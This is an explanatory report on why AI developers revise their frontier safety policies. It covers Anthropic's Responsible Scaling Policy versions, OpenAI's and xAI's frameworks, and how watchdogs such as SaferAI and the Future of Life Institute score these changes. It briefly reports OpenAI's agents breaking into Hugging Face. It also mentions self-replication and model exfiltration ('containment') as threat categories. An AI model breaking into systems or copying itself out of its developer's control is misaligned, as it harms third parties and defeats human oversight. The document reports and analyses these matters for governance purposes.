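# Why AI Companies Revise Their Safety Policies: What Watchdogs and Researchers Conclude

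## The policies, their revisions and the people who track them

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do about any it finds. These dangers are usually help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks element by element.

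The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now partly governs them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these laws let the companies decide what the rules say.

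All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always reserved the right to remove key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. A revision is therefore not in itself a broken promise, but the direction of the changes concerns outside observers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approach.

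### One rule, worked through

The core of a framework is a set of conditional rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer puts a certain safeguard in place, or else it pauses.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in May 2025, contains an if-then commitment based on a capability threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Crossing it triggers ASL-3, one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of safeguards numbered higher for more dangerous capabilities.

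The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a stolen copy. The deployment half covers ordinary use of the model. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions).

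Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), opens by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Suppose tests show that a finished model can help a biology graduate get most of the way to a weapon, and the classifiers still let too many jailbreaks through. Under the policy, Anthropic pauses deployment until the classifiers work.

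A company can instead change the rule. It can redraw the threshold so that the model no longer crosses it, weaken the required safeguard so that existing protections are enough, or attach conditions to the pause. Anthropic edited the safeguard in version 2.2 of its policy, the pause in version 3.0, and thresholds in several versions. Some of those edits tightened the policy or merely clarified it, so which part a company edits doesn't reveal its motive.

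OpenAI's rules also have two steps. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve developers' policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

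A revision is a dated change to a framework's text, which is different from a failure to follow that text. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its August 2025 framework that it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. This may have been a breach, but it involved no revision.

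### The revisions in dispute

Anthropic has the most detailed record. The change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a date for every version and a reason for most of them. OpenAI has published two versions of its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and added a companion document for legal purposes in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta show what METR found in force in December 2025.

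| Date | Document | The change in a line |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP v1.0 | First version |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP v2.0 | More flexible rules for testing and safeguards |
| February 2025 | xAI, draft framework | Largely placeholders |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP v2.1 | Adds a weapons threshold for state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
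| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Rewrite around three tracked categories of risk |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP v2.2 | Narrows the set of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Fuller version with a numerical honesty threshold |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment |
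| By December 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.0 | Full rewrite; drops the unilateral pause commitment |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.2 | Lets the Trust request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
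| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.3 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Companion document for California and EU law |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP v3.4 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all three, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

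Some companies also publish companion documents, which makes the policies harder to count. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the RSP. OpenAI describes its companion document as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation". The disputes over loosened promises are about the older, voluntary documents.

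As of the start of December 2026, Anthropic seems not to have released a numbered RSP later than version 3.4. On 10 November, however, it stated in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress in AI. Anthropic had reworded that threshold in April and again in July. It based the judgement on what it expects from future models, and according to a document from the day before, its newest released model had not met the threshold. This account comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter piece whose byline includes a bot, though it quotes the filing directly.

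Some of Anthropic's plans are now outside the RSP. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that "are not hard commitments", according to version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company can retire these goals without issuing a new version of the policy. It did this in October with a goal on testing its safeguards, which it had completed early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

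On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He also delayed the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that his own post recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) classes such steps as voluntary actions. They tighten Anthropic's practice, but they revise its policy only if they are written into it. A count of policy revisions will therefore miss some changes that tighten or loosen a company's practice.

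In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By late September the company was working on a framework to codify "safety cases", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk, and industries such as aviation already use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety cases as a process already in use and mentions a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company has held back. OpenAI does not appear to have finished version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by then.

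### The trackers

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. In an article setting out the project's findings up to March 2026, Gallagher argues for minimum standards in law, independent verification, and some barrier to companies weakening commitments once they become inconvenient. Her model is financial accounting, where public companies don't write the rules that auditors hold them to. The project's explanations for revisions therefore come from an advocate of reform, which is useful context but no reason to dismiss them.

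The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June, so it predates RSP v3.4 and the events of the autumn. FLI is open about its preferences. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and in the report FLI urges Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" of version 3.0.

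SaferAI, a governance and research nonprofit, rates companies' published frameworks in depth against risk management standards. FLI dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026. AI Lab Watch is Zach Stein-Perlman's one-person project, which assessed what the leading companies do to prevent catastrophe. FLI dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025, five months before RSP v3.0, so its scores cannot reflect the 2026 revisions.

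METR's position is more complicated because it devised this kind of policy, compares the results, and now also reviews Anthropic's risk reports from the inside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This access gives METR evidence that no other tracker has, but Anthropic partly controls the terms. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's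 founders, conceded that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation that analyses particular policies rather than keeping a running scorecard as FLI does. Its main contribution on this subject, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not honour. GovAI wants other developers to copy the new reporting requirements but worries that they will copy the weaker commitments instead.

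These observers overlap in methods, evidence and people. FLI's section on safety frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. When both organizations mark a framework down, their findings are therefore only partly independent. FLI's section on existential safety builds on AI Lab Watch's list of research, and Robert Trager, who joined the FLI panel this year, also holds a post at GovAI.

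A low grade also doesn't explain why a company revised its policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave two reasons for the April 2025 revision, a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and clearer operational guidance. The headline verdict in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". A reader can accept that verdict without taking a view on why OpenAI made the change. Gallagher, by contrast, names a cause when she writes that a company which pauses loses ground to competitors who won't.

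### Four drivers

The causes that observers propose fall under four heads, and they are easy to run together.

Competition here means the fear of losing ground to rivals. A company may loosen a rule years before it would constrain the company, with no particular product in mind, because it expects others to overtake it. The most recognisable sign of this in a policy is a competitor-contingent clause, which relaxes a requirement when rival developers do not meet a similar one.

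Release timing is a narrower driver than competition: a company changes a rule because it would block a particular launch. To show this, an observer needs a named model and a sequence of dates, ideally with test results showing that the model would have violated the old wording. The two drivers overlap because competitors are often the reason a launch feels urgent. If the company would have made the same edit without the launch, timing did not drive it, even if the two happened close together.

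Evidence means that the company learned a rule was wrong or unworkable. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for moving from testing every three months to every six, writing that the shorter cycle pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. A rule may be unworkable because nobody can measure what it requires, or because following it would be too great a burden while rivals carry on. Only the first counts as evidence here. Evidence is also the explanation that reflects best on a company, so the company's stated rationale isn't enough to establish it.

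The politics and law category covers pressure from governments, new legal duties, and governments' failure to act. Legal duties are the easiest to spot because the document usually names the statute, as OpenAI's companion framework does. Government inaction is harder to classify, because a company may argue that it cannot bind itself while no law binds its rivals. Anthropic's version 3.1 comes close to this argument. It attributes the change of approach to "a collective action problem" among developers and adds that the best remedy is probably outside governance of all of them, which could count as either competition or politics. A sensible test is what the observer thinks had changed by the time of the revision. The attribution belongs under competition if it was the conduct of rivals, and under politics and law if it was the prospect of regulation.

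## What the scorecards and academic studies measure

Trackers mostly compare an old policy with a new one, or score the current policy against a list of good practices, without explaining the company's reasons. Their work still matters to the argument about causes, because anyone explaining why a company loosened a rule must first establish that it did, and that is surprisingly hard for some of the best-known revisions.

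### Marking the text

SaferAI scores frameworks in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria and gives a written reason for each score. It adapts the criteria from older high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, and groups them into four equally weighted dimensions.

Risk identification covers how a company finds the dangers it should worry about, including ones it hasn't listed yet. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks start from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

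Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. SaferAI wants each threshold for danger paired with one for protection. A framework might state that once a model can talk a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, its filters must stop a certain share of attempts to get that help. Pause commitments, which apply when the company can't reach the required level of protection, also belong mainly to this dimension.

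Risk treatment covers the safeguards: filters and monitoring for ordinary use, security for the model's weights, and positive evidence of safety where those aren't enough. Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks it afterwards. OpenAI scored 90% on one governance criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and advises leadership. Anthropic was the only company with a dedicated risk executive.

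A practice scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the framework describes it to the highest possible standard. Scores depend heavily on wording. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may", because outsiders can hold a company only to a firm commitment.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
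|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best mark on every criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

The Anthropic row refers to version 2.2 of the RSP, so it predates the February 2026 rewrite and SaferAI's July 2026 ratings update.

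The researchers expected these low marks because they chose a benchmark that they describe as aspirational. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, told Semafor that many companies had taken a big step just by writing their plans down. An early academic scorecard used more lenient criteria and gave much higher scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with a group of 15 researchers, assessed companies against 42 policies from a UK government document on frontier AI safety, and the highest score was 82%. The gap between 82% and 34% is at least partly due to the different criteria, so it isn't evidence of a decline.

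The weighting also limits how well an overall score can reflect a revision. Anthropic's 21% for analysis and evaluation contributes about five points to its total of 34. If Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment and all its thresholds and lost all five points, it would still have ranked second of twelve, behind OpenAI.

The marks measure only what a company has written down. A company gets credit for having a danger threshold even if it is far too high, and loses no marks for ignoring its own framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

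The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. It credits the frameworks with being agile and specific to frontier AI, but finds that they often leave the basics implicit, including why a threshold is set where it is. Without that explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that later moves the threshold is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

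### One threshold before and after

Outside readers examined version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's first big rewrite, in unusual detail and disagreed about it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new version "more flexible and nuanced" and cited new capability thresholds, better testing procedures and new internal governance arrangements. The policy itself described good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and Anthropic wrote that it had drawn on lessons from the first year.

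SaferAI judged the new version a step backwards. Henry Papadatos, one of its researchers, objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and named safeguards with general descriptions and a promise to show later that it had met them. He had expected the policy to grow more specific as the technology matured. He also warned that the extra leeway could lead Anthropic to put scaling ahead of safety as competition intensified. This warning does not explain why Anthropic revised the policy.

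Papadatos's main example was a threshold for autonomy. In version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which the policy defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. In version 2.0, as he presented it, a model met the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up progress in AI.

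The new threshold includes a number that nobody can test directly. Anthropic estimated that "effective compute" had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods. To get the estimate, Anthropic multiplied 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. A dramatic acceleration meant two years of that growth in a single year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

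Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch raised several problems with this figure in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). A company can't observe effective compute directly, so it has to infer it from noisy benchmark results. By the time a company has seen a 1,000-fold year, it is already moving faster than that. The threshold is also harder to reach than the phrase "two years in one" suggests. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the contribution from better methods must rise from about 8-fold a year to about 290-fold. On the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for such growth, methods would have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

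Papadatos's comparison is imperfect because the old threshold concerned self-replication and the new one concerns AI research. The old rule is closer to what version 2.0 calls a checkpoint, which covers software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and could be precursors to self-replication or automated AI research. Version 1.0 described its tasks in similar terms and required ASL-3 protections for a model that passed half of them. Under version 2.0, Anthropic only *aimed* to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. This change seems to be better evidence of loosening than SaferAI's example.

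The old threshold was less precise than Papadatos made it sound. The policy's main text referred to a 50% success rate on "the tasks", but the appendix described a kind of task rather than giving a fixed list. Anthropic had tested a model on five examples and then treated the result as an early warning line. Stein-Perlman accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold, but withdrew the criticism after an Anthropic employee disputed it in the comments and another reader, who had worked through the old wording, mostly sided with the employee. People who follow these policies for a living disagreed about what the old rule required, so the claim that the new one is vaguer needs some care.

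In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter assessed SaferAI's verdict point by point. The commenter agreed that the new policy had a much higher threshold for AI research and a weaker standard for safe deployment, though not by much. They did not think the security standard had weakened, and they saw little change in the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. They agreed that the new policy was vaguer overall, but said the old one had never precisely defined its thresholds and safeguards.

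SaferAI's penalty was modest. Two weeks before the revision, TIME reported SaferAI's first ratings of six companies, in which Anthropic led with 2.2 out of 5, a "moderate" score. SaferAI reportedly cut this to 1.9 after the revision, though TIME's article came too early to confirm the lower figure. Both scores are well below the score of more than 4 that SaferAI required for "strong" risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its own account of the ratings.

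### What AI Lab Watch conceded

Stein-Perlman's view of version 2.0 was milder than SaferAI's, mainly because he accepted one of the changes. Anthropic had tried to list the safeguards a dangerous model would need in the original policy, but in the new one it came closer to promising that it would argue the case for its safeguards when the time came. He thought this was acceptable because it is hard to work out in advance exactly which safeguards will be needed and how to verify them.

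Stein-Perlman thought the change had a drawback. A policy of this kind fails what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, the AI researcher and prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be strong enough even if a company that doesn't take the danger seriously adopted it. Failing the test is a problem for a policy that Anthropic had called exportable. When the rules no longer specify the safeguards, nearly everything depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and under version 2.0 that was more or less the chief executive and one other officer. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside auditing instead.

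An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently do such an audit. Someone from METR answered that METR's capacity was limited, but that companies' willingness to share information and access was the bigger constraint. So even people who accepted Anthropic's reason for dropping specific safeguards disagreed about whether the company had done what it could to replace them.

Some of Stein-Perlman's other complaints were about single words, such as "routinely" in version 2.0. That version required Anthropic only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment and, if they had, to do another. If Anthropic checked every two months, it could find nothing due at five and a half months, check again at seven and a half, and go well past six months without breaking its rule. Stein-Perlman accepted, for the time being, the move from testing every three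 months to every six. The Anthropic employee insisted that the company intended a six-month limit. Stein-Perlman believed this, and said he objected mostly because he could no longer tell people that Anthropic had clearly committed to one.

He also noticed that the old policy covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's control, while the new one covered only security against theft.

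Version 2.0 also changed the conditions for relaxing the policy. The original had allowed for a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the new version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but wanted the acknowledgement to be much blunter, for example by including an estimate of expected deaths per year.

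None of this explains why Anthropic rewrote the policy. One commenter came closest, saying that the introduction felt written to impress regulators and asking what had led to it. Stein-Perlman approved of the direction of Anthropic's changes but thought the policy still fell short. He judged OpenAI's rewrite similarly six months later, calling it "inadequate" but still seeing it as an improvement.

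### Whether a score can register a revision

The scores published over time are not a reliable guide to whether frameworks are getting weaker, because they cover different material. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including research papers and model cards, while the later study looked only at frameworks. Semafor described the two as the same analysis, but Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in the first and 34% in the second measure different things.

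A company's score in one dimension can change by five or six points even when its policy has not been revised. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed marks for five companies on what looks like an earlier form of SaferAI's list, with the same numbering and the same 25% weight. It gave OpenAI 34% for that dimension, and a companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), gave it 27%. In the later study the first score fell to 28% and the second rose to 32%, although OpenAI had not revised its Preparedness Framework in between. At least one criterion had become stricter, since it first required a company to define its tolerance for most risks and later for all of them. The later study is also slightly inconsistent, giving OpenAI 35% for governance in its results table and 39% in its discussion.

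Stelling and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons of wording are much better evidence. Two companies changed their frameworks while the study was under way. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers to acceleration over "historical rates", which removes both the multiple and the baseline period. The earlier version named three internal councils that might review decisions, while the later one refers to an "appropriate governance function". Although these changes made its framework less precise, Google DeepMind was the only company in the study to cover all four of the risk areas examined.

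xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to having outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, outside teams may receive unredacted copies of its publications, and xAI "may" notify the police. On the other hand, its mark for risk identification was 5% in the July table and 22% in the later study, a bigger difference than re-marking alone would plausibly produce. The August version was a fuller document with softer promises.

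In its 2023 framework, OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for spotting new kinds of risk and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. The study found no such commitment in the current framework. Stein-Perlman could accept this finding and still call the 2025 rewrite an improvement, because a revision changes many things at once and the two assessments weigh them differently.

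The SaferAI researchers write that commitments sometimes weakened "without clear justification", but they don't claim that companies had hidden reasons. They allow that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly calibrated, or may have changed only what it discloses and not what it does. They come closest to attributing a cause when they say that the ambiguity may matter more if a change comes near an important deployment decision.

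The study also mentions version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which appeared while the paper was being finished. That version removed the unilateral pause commitment, the most important loosening in the dispute, but Anthropic published extensive reasoning with it. The study cites this as evidence that companies can explain their revisions, but does not test whether the stated rationale was true.

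### Seven reviewers and six averages

The AI Safety Index works differently from SaferAI's list. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

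FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, any reviewer lowered a company's grade for dropping a commitment.

The overall grade is a crude way to judge revisions because the safety frameworks domain is only one of six. On the American grade scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0, a company that loses a full point in that domain loses only about 0.17 points overall. Anthropic's overall score in July 2026 was 2.66. If its frameworks grade had been a full point lower, it would have scored 2.49, kept its C+ and stayed in first place.

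A small change in score can still change a company's grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the two most recent editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The line between those grades is 2.3, and OpenAI's score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 seven months later.

Between those editions, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral pause commitment, which FLI wants it to restore. Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. Its overall score barely changed because lower grades for risk assessment and information sharing offset gains elsewhere. FLI does not explain why the frameworks grade rose, but it praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to third-party audits, so some reviewers may have given those more weight than the loss of the pause commitment. The grade also covers the whole framework, while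 the criticism concerns one revision to it. The higher grade is, if anything, evidence against the claim that version 3.0 weakened the policy.

Among the other frameworks grades, Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D+ to D, while Meta's rose from D+ to C−. In late August 2026, FLI's site still listed the July edition as its latest; the previous winter edition had come out in December.

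FLI acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It says it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and grading consistently. Mistral, the French developer that came last, releases models that anyone can download and modify. It complained that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that FLI had contacted the company many times and never received a survey response.

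People at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and on its review panel discuss competition, but separately from the grades. In July 2025, FLI described the industry as a whole as unregulated, with competitive pressure that had far outpaced safety norms. A year later, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, came closer to saying that competition had led companies to weaken their commitments. In a comment that FLI published with the index, he said that the race for capabilities had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments. He did not quite say that the race had caused the retreat, and none of the 37 indicators tests whether it did.

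Some findings about the policies' wording bear more directly than any grade on why companies revise them. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief without formal peer review, identified six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anyone can check this against the documents, but showing that competition caused the revisions requires evidence about what the companies believed when they made them.

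## The case that competition dominates

Observers who blame competition start from what a company loses if it stops alone. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, gives the fullest version of this argument. It doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. She thinks the people at these companies aren't negligent, but that the system they work in produces predictable results.

### Why a promise would give way

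A company that pauses because its newest model has crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready falls behind rivals that keep training and selling. It loses more as the market grows. Companies can therefore easily promise to pause while the thresholds are far off, but the promise becomes harder to keep as models approach them.

A company might accept the loss if its backers allowed it to. Gallagher relies on Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that the economics of frontier AI leave companies little choice but to maximise profits. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and they argued that the investors and suppliers of computing power who fund them won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety has to act like a profit maximiser, or it loses the resources it needs to stay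 at the frontier.

The same company also writes the rule, judges its own compliance, and can amend the rule. Nineteen months before Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, Hermle and Leicht concluded that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

The prediction deserves more credit for the outcome than for the mechanism, because rivalry isn't the only thing that can make a rule inconvenient. The words "on their own" also matter, because companies can compete hard and still be unable to drop a rule that hurts them, as Gallagher's comparison with accounting implies. Her argument depends on both pressure from rivals and a company's freedom to rewrite its own rules, and her proposed remedies mostly address that freedom.

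Gallagher's best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. She cites Karnofsky's account of the pressure the old policy created, and comments about version 3.0 that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made to TIME. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Kaplan said Anthropic didn't feel it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher paraphrases this as Anthropic being unable to make such commitments while competitors are blazing ahead. Kaplan's wording is softer, since he described a judgement about what made sense and spoke of competitors conditionally.

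Executives still rarely name rivalry as a reason for dropping a safety promise. Admitting it is less flattering than claiming to have learned something, which makes the admission a little more credible, although it also shifts some of the blame onto other companies. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

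### What Anthropic removed and what it put in its place

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that requirement and split its plans into what it expects to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide plans unilaterally.

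The gap between Anthropic's commitments and the industry standard is widest for the most advanced models. For a model that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to continue meeting the standard. The standard is much higher for a model that could automate the work of top research teams. It calls for security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, and for internal controls that bind the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

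Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
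| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

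For now, "highly capable" refers only to a model that reaches the AI research threshold, which is two years of progress in one year. A model that could help build a biological weapon but fell short of this threshold would not trigger either promise to delay.

Anthropic could reach the research threshold at about the same time as two other developers, one careful and one not. Anthropic would have no significant lead, so the first promise wouldn't apply. The less careful developer couldn't show that its risks were contained, so the second promise wouldn't apply either. Anthropic would therefore be free to go ahead just when rivalry is fiercest. It also owes no delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

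If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must still publish a comparison with those developers. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer approve it.

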